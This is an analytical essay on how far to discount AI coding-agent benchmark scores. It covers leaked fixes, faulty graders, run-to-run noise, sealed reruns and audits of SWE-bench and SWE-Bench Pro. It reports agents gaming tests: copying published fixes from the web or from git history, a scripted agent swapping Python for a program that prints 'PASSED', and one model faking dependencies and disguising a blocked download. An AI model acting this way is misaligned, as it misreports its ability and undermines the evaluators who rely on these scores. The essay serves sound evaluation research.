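# How far to discount headline AI agent benchmark scores in forecasting and policy

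## What an agent benchmark score measures and how it can be wrong

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a terminal or a web browser. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an automatic check for each, and its headline score is usually the percentage of tasks the agent passes. Developers report these scores in launch announcements, and researchers plot them over time to judge how fast AI is improving.

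Benchmark scores often change when someone examines how the agents got them. Some fall because agents had looked up answers instead of working them out, and others rise because the grading had marked correct work as wrong. The right correction therefore depends on what went wrong. Following one task from start to finish is the easiest way to see the possibilities.

### One bug fix from start to finish

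Django, a widely used Python toolkit for building websites, once accepted usernames that ended in an invisible newline character. Someone reported the bug under the title "UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames", and the report later became a task in SWE-bench, the benchmark that set the format for most coding tests since. Django compared each username with a pattern ending in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final newline. The developers fixed the bug by replacing `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end, on two lines of one file. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces their fix.

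In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected tasks like this one automatically. They gathered about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 open-source Python projects and kept the accepted ones that resolved a reported issue and also changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after each change and dropped any task where no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. Many of the later problems arise because people wrote these tests to check one particular fix, not to judge someone else's solution to the same problem.

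To run the Django task, an evaluator starts a container, an isolated software environment, with Django's code as it was just before the fix. The harness is the software around the model that provides tools and prompts and sets time limits and network access. It passes the issue text to the model and runs the commands the model writes. A typical agent searches for the validator, reproduces the bug, edits the pattern, runs any tests it can access and stops. Its changes then go into a patch, a file listing the altered lines.

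The grader (the program that decides whether an attempt passes) applies the patch and runs tests that the agent has never seen. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should succeed on the repaired code; in this example, one submits a username with a trailing newline and checks that Django rejects it. Pass-to-pass tests check that everything else still works, and the median SWE-bench task has 51 of them. The attempt passes only if every test in both groups succeeds.

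The evaluator repeats this for every task and divides the number of passes by the number of tasks to get the pass rate, which papers often call pass@1 when each task gets one attempt. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* stresses that this rate measures the model and the harness together. An agent can't run without a harness, and the same model may score differently in a different one.

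### The benchmarks behind most of the numbers

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 with the creators of SWE-bench. It contains 500 of the original tasks, which software engineers had screened for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. It was the standard coding score in model launches until OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) reports that 161 of the tasks need only one or two changed lines, about the size of the Django fix.

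Their own benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, has 1,865 larger tasks from 41 code repositories, and published scores are usually for the 731 public ones. The reference solutions change an average of 107 lines across about four files. Each task comes with written requirements and the names of any new functions the tests depend on. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes an October 2026 revision that keeps 642 of the public tasks.

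Terminal-Bench covers a broader range of tasks. An agent gets a command line and an instruction, such as compiling a program, training a model or configuring a server, and tests inspect the result. Scores depend heavily on the version. Versions 2.0 and 2.1 have 89 tasks, version 3.0 replaced them in July 2026 with 74 harder ones, and version 4.0 followed in August with 66. Terminal-Bench lists Anthropic's model Fable 5, running in the Claude Code harness, at 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0. Its maintainers now number releases by how much work is needed to update old results. Changing the tasks or the agent's memory and time limits requires running the agents again, while repairing a grader only requires regrading the saved work.

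### Four problems that "inflated" runs together

Dan and colleagues call a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) adds that succeeding at the task should require the ability under test. An agent that downloads the Django patch from GitHub should pass by the first standard, because the bug is gone. But the task fails the second, because the agent succeeded without doing any debugging.

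An agent that copies the existing fix gets an unearned pass. The fix has been public for years, so an agent with network access can find it online, and an agent whose container includes the project's full history may find it there. Both are cases of solution leakage, in which the answer is available while the test runs. An agent can also get an unearned pass by attacking the grader. Dan and colleagues wrote a scripted agent that edits no source file and instead replaces the Python program in its container with one that prints "PASSED". It got full marks under the original SWE-Bench Pro harness.

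From here on, "cheating" means passing a task in a way that defeats what its designers meant to measure, regardless of motive. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), define it by the gap between what a task should measure and how it was implemented. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, adds that the evaluator's intent decides what counts, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, puts more weight on rules, and its definition covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task disallows. The two definitions mostly agree, but they could differ on an agent that copies a patch when it has open network access and no instruction about using it. CAISI's definition is more useful here because a copied patch is equally weak evidence of debugging ability whether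 or not a rule forbade copying it.

Contamination also produces unearned passes. If Django's repaired code was in the training data, a model may reproduce the fix from memory. Because the model doesn't look anything up, cutting off network access doesn't prevent this, and the record of its steps can resemble honest work.

Graders can also misjudge honest work. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, the tests exercised only the error paths of a new caching feature, so code that never cached anything would pass. Such a false acceptance raises the score. In another, agents followed the instruction and reported an application's name as "Sample.app", but the hidden test accepted only "Sample", because the original developers had stripped the ending and nobody had put that in the instruction. Such a false rejection lowers the score.

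Which of the two dominates depends partly on how good the agent is. Let q be the share of tasks that the agent really solves, r the chance that the grader rejects a correct solution, and a the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The reported pass rate is then

p = q(1 − r) + (1 − q)a

and the error, p − q, is a(1 − q) − rq. Suppose both faults occur 5% of the time. An agent that really solves 20% of tasks scores 23%, three points too high, while one that really solves 90% scores 86%, four points too low. The grader is the same in both cases; a strong agent simply gives it more correct solutions to reject. Real faults are less regular than this, because they sit in particular tasks and do not strike at random, but the tendency survives. As agents improve, Dan and colleagues observe, a growing share of the failures that remain comes from defects in the tasks.

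Scores also contain noise from the test's settings and from chance. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a Terminal-Bench task that involves fitting a statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing many data-science packages. This works if the container has plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the container crashes before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and never hit the limit. Two evaluators with different memory settings could therefore rank the same two models differently without either making a mistake.

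A benchmark score depends partly on chance, because an agent that passes a task on one run may fail it on the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) points out that most papers report a single run per task. The limited number of tasks adds further uncertainty. If the tasks are treated as independent draws from a larger pool, the standard error of a pass rate p over n tasks is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For an agent that scores 80%, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and 4.9 points on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the error from the agent's inconsistency but not the error from the choice of tasks. Chance alone does not bias scores in either direction, but publishing only the best result from several configurations tends to bias them upward.

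A score can be free of all these faults and still support much weaker conclusions than people draw from it. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) borrows two concepts from psychological testing. Content validity concerns whether a test covers the whole of an ability or only the part that is easy to measure, and criterion validity concerns whether scores track some outside measure of that ability. The Django task covers a well-described bug with a two-line fix, in a project with an extensive test suite. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganizes a team around it. Ganhotra mostly blames hidden faults in the number. But the director's decision would still be poorly supported if the 70% were exactly right, because the benchmark doesn't test sorting incoming bug reports,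 asking users what they meant or writing code that colleagues will accept.

Where cheating, grader faults or noise affect a score, the remedy is to correct it, or at least to put an honest range around it. If the score is right but the tasks are narrow, the remedy is to draw a narrower conclusion, because changing the score would only make it wrong.

### Raw, disqualified and sealed scores

Evaluators who suspect cheating can report three scores for the same agent. The raw score is the pass rate as first reported, including any passes obtained by cheating. The disqualified score counts those passes as failures, which is METR's standard practice. The sealed score comes from rerunning the agent with the known shortcuts to the answer blocked.

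Suppose an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks, and a reviewer finds that it copied the published fix in 12 of them. The raw score is 80%, and the disqualified score, which counts those 12 as failures, is 68%. The evaluator then closes the network, removes the project history and runs the agent again. This time it solves 7 of the 12 tasks by itself, so if nothing else changes, the sealed score is 75%. The sealed score is higher than the disqualified score because an agent that copies an answer may well have been able to produce it. Most readers want to know how many tasks the agent can solve without copying, and the sealed score comes closer to measuring this than the disqualified score, which counts only the tasks it demonstrably solved that way in the first run.

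Undetected cheating leaves a disqualified score too high, and false alarms push it too low. A sealed score requires a new run, so it can differ by chance, and sealing blocks only the routes to cheating that someone thought of. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes a sealed setup built at Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool. It replaces the project history with a single starting snapshot and blocks the network except for sites that distribute software packages. In the stricter protocol of Dan and colleagues, the container can reach only the model, and a fresh container grades the patch, so tampering with the old one has no effect on the grade.

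Sealing can also remove resources an honest engineer would use, such as online documentation. Jain accepts that some benchmarks legitimately test how well agents exploit everything around them, and for those an open network is part of the task. Terminal-Bench 3.0, for example, leaves the internet open but instructs agents not to search for solutions to the specific tasks. A sealed score below the raw one is therefore strong evidence of leakage on a benchmark built from old public bugs, and weaker evidence elsewhere. None of the three figures accounts for contamination or a faulty grader. If the hidden test accepts only "Sample", an agent that answers "Sample.app" fails it even in a sealed container.

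### What an error costs, and whom

Forecasters care mostly about trends. If every score is five points too high, the slope of the trend is still right and the forecast date shifts by a fixed amount. An error that grows from one model to the next is worse because it makes the slope wrong. Suppose scores rise by 10 points a year, but 4 of those points come from agents getting better at finding leaked answers. A forecaster who extends the raw trend expects a further 30-point gain in three years, but at the underlying rate of 6 points a year it takes five. The same concern applies to METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes this measure as "Exhibit A" for exponential growth in AI capabilities.

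Developers use scores to help decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which their own safety rules require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* gives such decisions as a reason to care about faulty tasks. A score that is too low is a much more serious error for a developer than one that is too high, because it can put a dangerous model into use with weak safeguards, while a score that is too high leads to delay and unnecessary restrictions. Discounting a score is therefore risky for a safety team, even though it seems cautious to a company buying a coding tool. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, its estimate depended so heavily on the treatment of cheating that it considered none of the resulting figures robust. It still judged the model to be below OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement,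 based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend.

A benchmark score can change after regulators have acted on it. A regulatory trigger, a legal condition that places extra duties on a model or its developer, has to apply equally to everyone on a given date. If a law tied that condition to a benchmark, a later downward correction would mean that a developer had carried out duties it never owed, and an upward one would mean that a model had been on the market without safeguards the law required. NIST also warns that loopholes penalize models that follow the intent of the instructions more closely, so of two equally capable models, the one that copies its answers could score above a legal threshold while the other stays below it.

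## Running the same agents again with the answers out of reach

An evaluator can measure how much solution leakage adds to an agent's score by running the agent again with the answers out of reach and comparing the two scores. Cursor did this in 2026 for several leading models, and other groups have run narrower versions of the experiment.

### Cursor's audit and rerun

Jain started with transcripts of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, at maximum reasoning effort, attempting the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. An AI auditor read each task description and every step the agent took, then judged whether the agent had retrieved the known answer, without seeing whether the attempt had passed. In 57% of all attempts, the agent found the accepted fix or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it searched the project history in its own container for the later commit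 (a saved change to the code) that fixed the bug. Of the attempts that passed, 63% had retrieved the fix.

Sometimes an agent could tell from the container that an answer existed. One task came from a 2019 bug in jq, a command-line tool for handling data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the installed copy of jq, but that copy was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent inferred that someone had already fixed it and started looking for the fix. In another case, an agent came across a web page that mirrored the benchmark, including the hidden tests and the reference patch.

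Cursor then reran the agents in its sealed setup. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6's score changed by less than one point.

Composer 2.5, which Cursor sells, had the largest drop of the models tested on SWE-Bench Pro, and Jain writes that Cursor doesn't consider the model's raw score there reliable. Cursor's interest in selling the model is therefore less reason than usual to distrust the comparison. But Cursor also maintains a private benchmark and uses the study to argue for private benchmarks, which gives it another interest in the result. Jain gives no error rate for the auditor, so the 63% figure deserves less trust than the before-and-after scores, which don't depend on the auditor.

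### How sealing reorders a leaderboard

Jain also compared 18 combinations of model and reasoning effort on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark of 300 tasks in programming languages other than Python. All 18 scored lower after sealing, by 0.3 to 9.1 points. The table gives each model's scores at its highest effort setting and the range of drops across all its settings.

| Model | Settings tested | Raw score (%) | Sealed score (%) | Drop at this setting | Drops across settings |
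|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 5 | 91.16 | 82.03 | 9.1 | 3.8 to 9.1 |
| Opus 4.7 | 5 | 84.80 | 80.47 | 4.3 | 1.6 to 5.1 |
| Opus 4.6 | 2 | 76.33 | 76.06 | 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| Composer 2.5 | 1 | 79.15 | 71.60 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 77.80 | 74.40 | 3.4 | 1.1 to 3.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 79.00 | 75.20 | 3.8 | 3.5 to 3.8 |

Composer 2.5 ranks ninth of the 18 by raw score and last by sealed score. The Opus rows matter more to a forecaster because they show an error that grows between versions, which makes the slope of a trend wrong. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the raw score rose by 14.8 points and the sealed score by 6.0, so about 60% of the apparent progress came from leakage.

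The size of the drop also seems to depend on the effort setting. Opus 4.8 lost 8 to 9 points at its two highest settings and 4 to 5 at the other three. A longer attempt may give the agent more chances to look for the answers.

### Why most copied passes survive

Copying inflated the score by far less than 63%. Opus 4.8 passed 87.1% of the tasks on SWE-Bench Pro, and 63% of those passes were copies, so it passed about 55% of all tasks by copying. Counting those passes as failures gives a disqualified score of about 32%. The sealed score was 73%, some 40 points higher, because the agent could solve most of the tasks it had copied without help.

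Let R be the raw score, c the share of all tasks that the agent passed by copying, and s the share of those copied tasks that it could have solved by itself. If sealing changes nothing else, then

disqualified score = R − c

sealed score = R − c(1 − s)

Since s lies between 0 and 1, the sealed score must fall between the disqualified score and the raw score. For Opus 4.8, s is about 0.74, so the inflation, c(1 − s), is 14 points, or about a quarter of the copied share.

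That value of s comes from totals, but Dan and colleagues checked individual tasks in their work on SWE-Bench Pro. An unnamed frontier model copied the reference solution verbatim from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed. When they blocked GitHub, the model still passed 237 of those tasks, or 68%. Disqualifying all 351 passes would have lowered its score by 48 points, while the 114 passes it lost without GitHub were worth about 16. So two companies using different methods found that when a model had copied the answer to a task, it had roughly a two-in-three to three-in-four chance of passing without it.

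Even the 114 probably overstates the effect of leakage, because agents' results vary between runs. Dan and colleagues cite a separate repair of the same benchmark in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes. If chance can produce new passes, it must also have caused some of the new failures, including on tasks the model had passed without using leaks.

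An evaluator who has transcripts but can't afford a rerun can estimate the sealed score from the agent's pass rate on the tasks it didn't copy, (R − c)/(1 − c). The two should be close if the agent is equally likely to copy on easy and hard tasks. For Opus 4.8 the estimate is 71%, against a measured 73%. The estimate will be too high if the agent mostly looks up answers to the tasks it finds hard, because the remaining tasks are easier.

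### When the sealed score falls outside the range

An experiment at Amazon makes it possible to test this reasoning on more models. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) ran 17 models on SWE-Bench Pro under two conditions, with the internet disabled in both. The conditions differed only in whether the container's project history still included commits made after the task's starting point. They counted a leak as confirmed when a passing agent had displayed the exact commit containing the fix. Most models' scores barely changed, but four lost more than three points. The table compares those four with Opus 4.8. The disqualified score is the raw score minus the copied passes.

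| Model and source | Raw (%) | Disqualified (%) | Sealed (%) | Pass rate on uncopied tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, Jain | 87.1 | 32.2 | 73.0 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder Next, Gupta and colleagues | 57.8 | 39.6 | 43.4 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4, Gupta and colleagues | 59.9 | 54.6 | 56.6 | 57.6 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Gupta and colleagues | 53.7 | 49.4 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Opus 4.6, Gupta and colleagues | 57.5 | 52.8 | 50.6 | 55.4 |

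The sealed score lies between the other two in four of the five cases, but its position in that range varies a lot. Opus 4.8 kept most of its copied passes, while Qwen3-Coder Next lost most of them. The shortcut's answer is one to five points too high for all four Amazon models, possibly because they copied mainly on hard tasks or because the count missed some of the copying.

Opus 4.6 falls below the range, probably because the Amazon count is too low. The count leaves out cases where an agent reads the fix by printing the full log, comparing branches or opening a later release that contains the same edit, so Gupta and colleagues call it a lower bound. A disqualified score based on a partial count is too high, so the sealed score can fall below it.

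An agent can, by chance, score higher when the answers are out of reach. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.0% with the future commits available and 54.5% without them, a difference Gupta and colleagues attribute to ordinary variation between runs.

Time limits can make the rerun score too low. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) reports that on Commit0, a benchmark that asks agents to rewrite code removed from a project, the model MiniMax-M2.5 took 1,404 seconds once it could no longer copy, up from 376. If a benchmark's time limit suits agents that copy, some agents will run out of time on tasks they could have solved.

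Blocked agents may also find another way to cheat, which leaves the sealed score too high even if it stays inside the range. When Dan and colleagues closed the network, some agents that couldn't download a software dependency made a fake one. Gemini 3.8 Flash did this on three tasks, and in a separate run it disguised a download request as traffic to the model's own server, the one address still open. The attempts with fake dependencies passed in the agent's own container but failed in a clean one, so an evaluator who sealed the network but graded in the agent's container would have counted them as passes.

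### Whether newer models copy more

Jain concludes that this behavior is far more common in newer, more sophisticated models than in older ones. The Amazon data partly support this. Removing future commits lowered the scores of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5 by at most 0.2 points and that of Sonnet 4.6 by 3.7 points. Opus 4.5 lost 0.9 points and Opus 4.6 lost 6.9. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.2 lost 0.6 points and GPT-5.4 lost 3.3.

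Other results don't fit a steady rise in copying with each release. In Cursor's runs, GPT-5.5 had slightly smaller drops than GPT-5.4 at the same settings. Qwen3-Coder Next lost 14.4 points in Amazon's runs, while the later Qwen3.6 27B lost 1.7. Dan and colleagues left the network open for Opus 5, the successor to Opus 4.8, and only 32 of its 642 attempts (5%) contacted a code-hosting site. Cursor's auditor caught Opus 4.8 taking a fix from the web in 57% of attempts. The two groups used different harnesses and effort settings, so the comparison is rough, but a gap that large is evidence against a steady rise.

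The same model's score can also fall by very different amounts depending on who runs the test. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.6 lost less than a point at Cursor and nearly seven at Amazon, even though Amazon closed only one of the two routes to the answer. Results on SWE-bench Multilingual differ in a similar way. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with and without access to future commits, using a harness called OpenClaw and blocking the web in both conditions. None of the eight scored higher without the commits, and Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points. At Cursor, which closed both routes, it lost between 1.6 and 5.1 points.

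Prompts probably explain some of this. Jain notes that attempts to cheat increased when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. Gupta and colleagues tested the effect of prompts directly by telling four Qwen models to read a file's history before editing it, which is ordinary advice for a programmer. Qwen3.5 27B had shown no measurable leakage under its normal prompt, but with this instruction its score rose from 47.4% to 55.5% because reading the history led it to the fixes.

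Two groups independently found that leakage grew across recent Claude releases. But each leakage figure describes a model in a particular harness with a particular prompt, so these experiments don't support increasing the discount by a fixed amount with each new generation.

### Corrections to published scores

The Chinese coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 launched with a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. Zhong and colleagues recount that this evaluation used outdated containers, which exposed future patches in the project history. The developers' *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives 76.2% and doesn't mention the earlier figure, so a forecaster who had recorded the launch score would not learn from the report that it needed correcting. In the report's comparison table, 81.4% would have put the model first, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.9%, but 76.2%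 puts it behind four other models and level with Gemini 3 Pro.

Commit0 needed larger corrections, because its designers had left the original code in the project history. Zhong and colleagues discovered this with a tool that highlights actions one model takes much more often than others. The benchmark's maintainers then removed the history and rescored the affected models. MiniMax-M2.5 fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models fell by about 12.5 points each. Every score is a multiple of one-sixteenth, which suggests that the benchmark has only 16 tasks. If so, the scores are imprecise, and a fall of 12.5 points is a difference of two tasks.

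Some evaluators now block agents' access to the answers before reporting any scores. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives agents no network access and deletes all history after the original bug report. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes an evaluation that bars web fetching and two commands for reading history, `git log` and `git show`. Where a harness can't enforce the ban on those commands, the evaluators search the transcripts afterwards and fail any passing attempt that used either one.

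That mixed approach gives some agents a sealed score and others a disqualified score, and the two can be 40 points apart for the same model, as the Opus 4.8 figures show. The rule also fails agents that glanced at the log and learned nothing from it, and it misses agents that read the fix through a different command.

Partial sealing has a similar weakness. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that found a fix with a single search of the project history for the bug's number. Web search leads to the same fix, so blocking only one route isn't enough. An evaluator who reports that "internet access was disabled" still needs to say whether the agent could search the project history.

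### What sealing can wrongly remove

The agent that searched the history for the bug's number did what a human developer would do, as the vulnerability-patching paper acknowledges. Old commits show why code looks the way it does and often when a fault first appeared. Epoch AI and Gupta and colleagues delete only the commits that come after the bug. Cursor removes the whole history, so its agents lose some legitimate help along with the answers. But its method is easier to get right, because with selective deletion a forgotten branch or tag can keep a later commit within reach.

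Blocking the web also has drawbacks. Bug reports often contain links and screenshots, and *Yet Even Less Is Even Better* acknowledges that an agent without web access may not get the whole description of the problem. Its evaluators judged the risk of leakage to be worse. Some tasks can't run without downloads, so Cursor leaves package sites open. Those sites could also leak answers, because they may carry a later release of the project the agent is repairing, with the fix included. Jain calls the filter a "best-effort control".

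Part of Opus 4.8's 14-point drop could therefore come from losing access to documentation and commit history rather than to answers. Opus 4.6 gives some reason to doubt that this part is large, because it lost less than a point on the same tasks under the same restrictions. If the tasks required reading online documentation or old commits, its score should have fallen further. However, a newer model might make better use of such material.

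Fresh tasks avoid the trade-off. If nobody has published a fix, the agent can keep access to the web and the full project history without being able to find the answer there. Jain gives this as a reason for preferring benchmarks built from private code, where agents can use their tools as they would in real work.

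## Checking the tasks and the graders

An agent's score depends on the grader even when the agent runs in a sealed container, and grading errors can make the score too high or too low. Evaluators look for these errors by reading the tasks and tests, or by getting a second opinion on the agents' patches and comparing it with the grader's result. Most of the errors they have found make scores too low, partly because such errors are easier to find.

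### Correcting a score for grader errors

In the earlier formula for the reported pass rate, p = q(1 − r) + (1 − q)a, r is the grader's false-rejection rate and a its false-acceptance rate. Solving for q, the share of tasks the agent really solves, gives the true rate:

q = (p − a)/(1 − a − r)

Suppose an agent scores 60% and the grader accepts 10% of wrong solutions. If the grader also rejects 20% of correct ones, the true rate is 0.50/0.70, or 71%. If it rejects only 2% of correct ones, the true rate is 0.50/0.88, or 57%. The reported score is 11 points too low in the first case and 3 points too high in the second, so someone who has measured only how often the grader accepts wrong solutions can't tell whether the score is too high or too low.

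If a grader accepts a fraction a of wrong solutions and rejects a fraction r of correct ones, the two errors cancel when an agent's true success rate q equals a/(a + r). With a at 10% and r at 20%, that happens at 33%, so the grader overstates the success rates of agents below that level and understates those of agents above it. With r at 2%, the errors cancel at 83%.

Grader errors also shrink the differences between agents. A one-point gap in true success rate appears as a gap of 1 − a − r points, which is 0.7 in the first example. If an agent's reported score rises from 40% to 60% under that grader, its true success rate has risen from 43% to 71%. A forecaster who follows a benchmark with an error-prone grader will therefore underestimate the pace of progress, even though the grader never changes.

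The formula doesn't correct for solution leakage. A copied fix is correct code, so q includes it, and dividing by 1 − a − r scales up the copied passes along with the rest. Leakage therefore has to be removed from the score before the formula is applied, for instance through a sealed rerun.

### The faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the benchmark. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers independently reviewed each task, and a second team checked every problem they raised. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

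In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the original fix that a correct solution doesn't need. One task is to make Python type hints appear in the diagrams that the tool pylint draws. The tests import a helper function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution without a function of that name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description left out. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but the developers had fixed three bugs in the same change, and the tests cover all three. Another 5.1% had other problems.

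The 59.4% figure amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, a 2026 paper on judging patches without running tests, warns that the rate comes from a selected hard subset and can't be applied to the whole benchmark. OpenAI's audit mostly found tests that reject correct solutions, but *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as having found flawed tests that incorrect solutions could pass.

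A model that scored 80.9% failed about 95 of the 500 tasks. If those included all 82 faulty ones, it passed 97% of the other 418, leaving almost no room to measure further improvement. But models can pass some faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which OpenAI took as a sign that the model had memorized fixes. If 31 of the first model's passes were also on faulty tasks, its pass rate on the other 418 would be 89%. Excluding the faulty tasks would therefore plausibly raise its score by 8 to 16 points, a wide range for a benchmark whose leading scores had moved by six.

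OpenAI's choice of tasks also limits what the audit can show about whether faulty tests make scores too low or too high. The audit covered tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, so it would find tests that fail models for correct work. It left out the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently, which is where most tests that accept wrong work would be, because those tests let models pass.

### Two audits of SWE-Bench Pro

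OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. This time OpenAI started from the whole set, using an automatic filter that read the instructions, the tests and some models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task inside the project's code, where they could run tests and check whether nearby files settled an ambiguity. A researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task.

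The agents and researcher judged 200 SWE-Bench Pro tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). In summary, OpenAI puts the share at about 30%. In July 2026 it retracted its recommendation of the benchmark and did not name a replacement.

Unlike the earlier audit, this one found a fair number of weak tests. The engineers chose low test coverage, which lets incomplete fixes pass, as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. The other categories, which mainly cause correct or reasonable work to fail, were overly strict tests, instructions that omit something the tests require, and misleading instructions.

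Some agents must have passed broken tasks despite their faulty instructions or tests. By the engineers' count, about 25% of the benchmark has faults that reject good solutions, excluding the low-coverage tasks. If agents always failed those tasks, none could score above about 75%, but the best reported score was already 80.3%. Agents may have guessed an unstated convention from the surrounding code, or copied or remembered the original fix. Using the share of broken tasks as r in the correction formula therefore overcorrects, and gives the strongest agents a true rate above 100%.

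*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) checks every task in both benchmarks for overly specific tests, including the tasks that models pass. A panel of automated judges flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 35% of public SWE-Bench Pro tasks. Most of the Verified cases were mild, and the judges rated only 39 tasks (8%) as significant, compared with 115 (16%) on Pro. OpenAI's figures, 16% for Verified and 25% for Pro once the low-coverage tasks are removed, both fall between the share rated significant and the total share flagged.

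The judges' agreement with each other, corrected for chance, was only about 0.6, where 1 is complete agreement. The panel also misses some real faults. The Pro set included 75 tasks already known to have overly specific tests, and the reported totals imply that the panel flagged 57 of them, or 76%. But two quite different methods both indicate that the problem affects a sizeable minority of tasks and is worse on Pro, which many developers had adopted as the cleaner benchmark.

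### Datacurve's error rates

Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, tried to measure directly how often graders misjudge an attempt, which a count of faulty tasks doesn't show. According to Noqta, Datacurve sampled 30 tasks each from SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE and ran ten model configurations on them three times. An AI model then judged whether each patch did what the task requested, ignoring the benchmark's own verdict. On SWE-Bench Pro, the false-positive rate was 8.5% and the false-negative rate 24.0% across 789 runs. On DeepSWE, the rates were 0.3% and 1.1% across 735 runs.

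The denominator of these percentages makes a large difference. The table shows how GPT-5.5's published score of 58.6% on SWE-Bench Pro changes under three readings.

| Share that 8.5% and 24.0% refer to | GPT-5.5 after correction |
|---|---|
| All runs | 74% |
| Wrong solutions and correct solutions | 74% |
| Passing runs and failing runs | 64% |

On the first reading, the corrected score is 58.6 − 8.5 + 24.0, or about 74%. The second uses the formula above and happens to give almost the same answer. Noqta also writes that the benchmark grades roughly a third of trials incorrectly. This fits only the first reading, where the two error rates add up to 32.5%. On either of the others, the overall error rate couldn't exceed 24%. So 74% is the better guess, but only if the average error rates across ten model configurations also hold for GPT-5.5.

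The error rates are uncertain because the hundreds of verdicts from three runs of ten configurations all come from the same 30 tasks. If a faulty test rejects nearly every correct solution to its task, the effective sample size is closer to 30 than to 789. The 24% error rate would then have a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be below 10% or close to 40%.

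The false-negative count also depends on how reliable the AI judge is. If the judge is too lenient and approves a faulty patch that the benchmark's tests correctly reject, Datacurve counts a false negative. The same judge very rarely disagreed with DeepSWE's grader, which is some evidence against this. But Datacurve wrote DeepSWE, so its tests and its judge may apply the same standard of correctness. Datacurve also had an obvious commercial interest in finding that a rival's grader was bad and its own was good. I would put much more weight on the direction of the result than on its exact size, because the direction agrees with OpenAI's audit, which OpenAI published while retracting its own advice.

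Datacurve also found agents looking up the answers. According to VentureBeat, the SWE-Bench Pro containers included the full project history, and Datacurve gave the verdict "CHEATED" to runs in which Claude models passed by finding the original fix there. Those passes make scores too high, the opposite effect of the false rejections. In mid-June 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index. The Decoder reports that the firm did so because of the copying.

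Both problems affect the comparison between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, whose published score was 64.3%. Applying the formula with Datacurve's two rates as a and r widens Opus 4.7's lead from 5.7 points to 8.4. But if Opus 4.7 copied some of its passing solutions, the correction enlarges a lead that was partly unearned. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* adds that Anthropic's own checks had flagged some of the problems as possibly memorized, and that Anthropic published the 64.3% without saying which ones.

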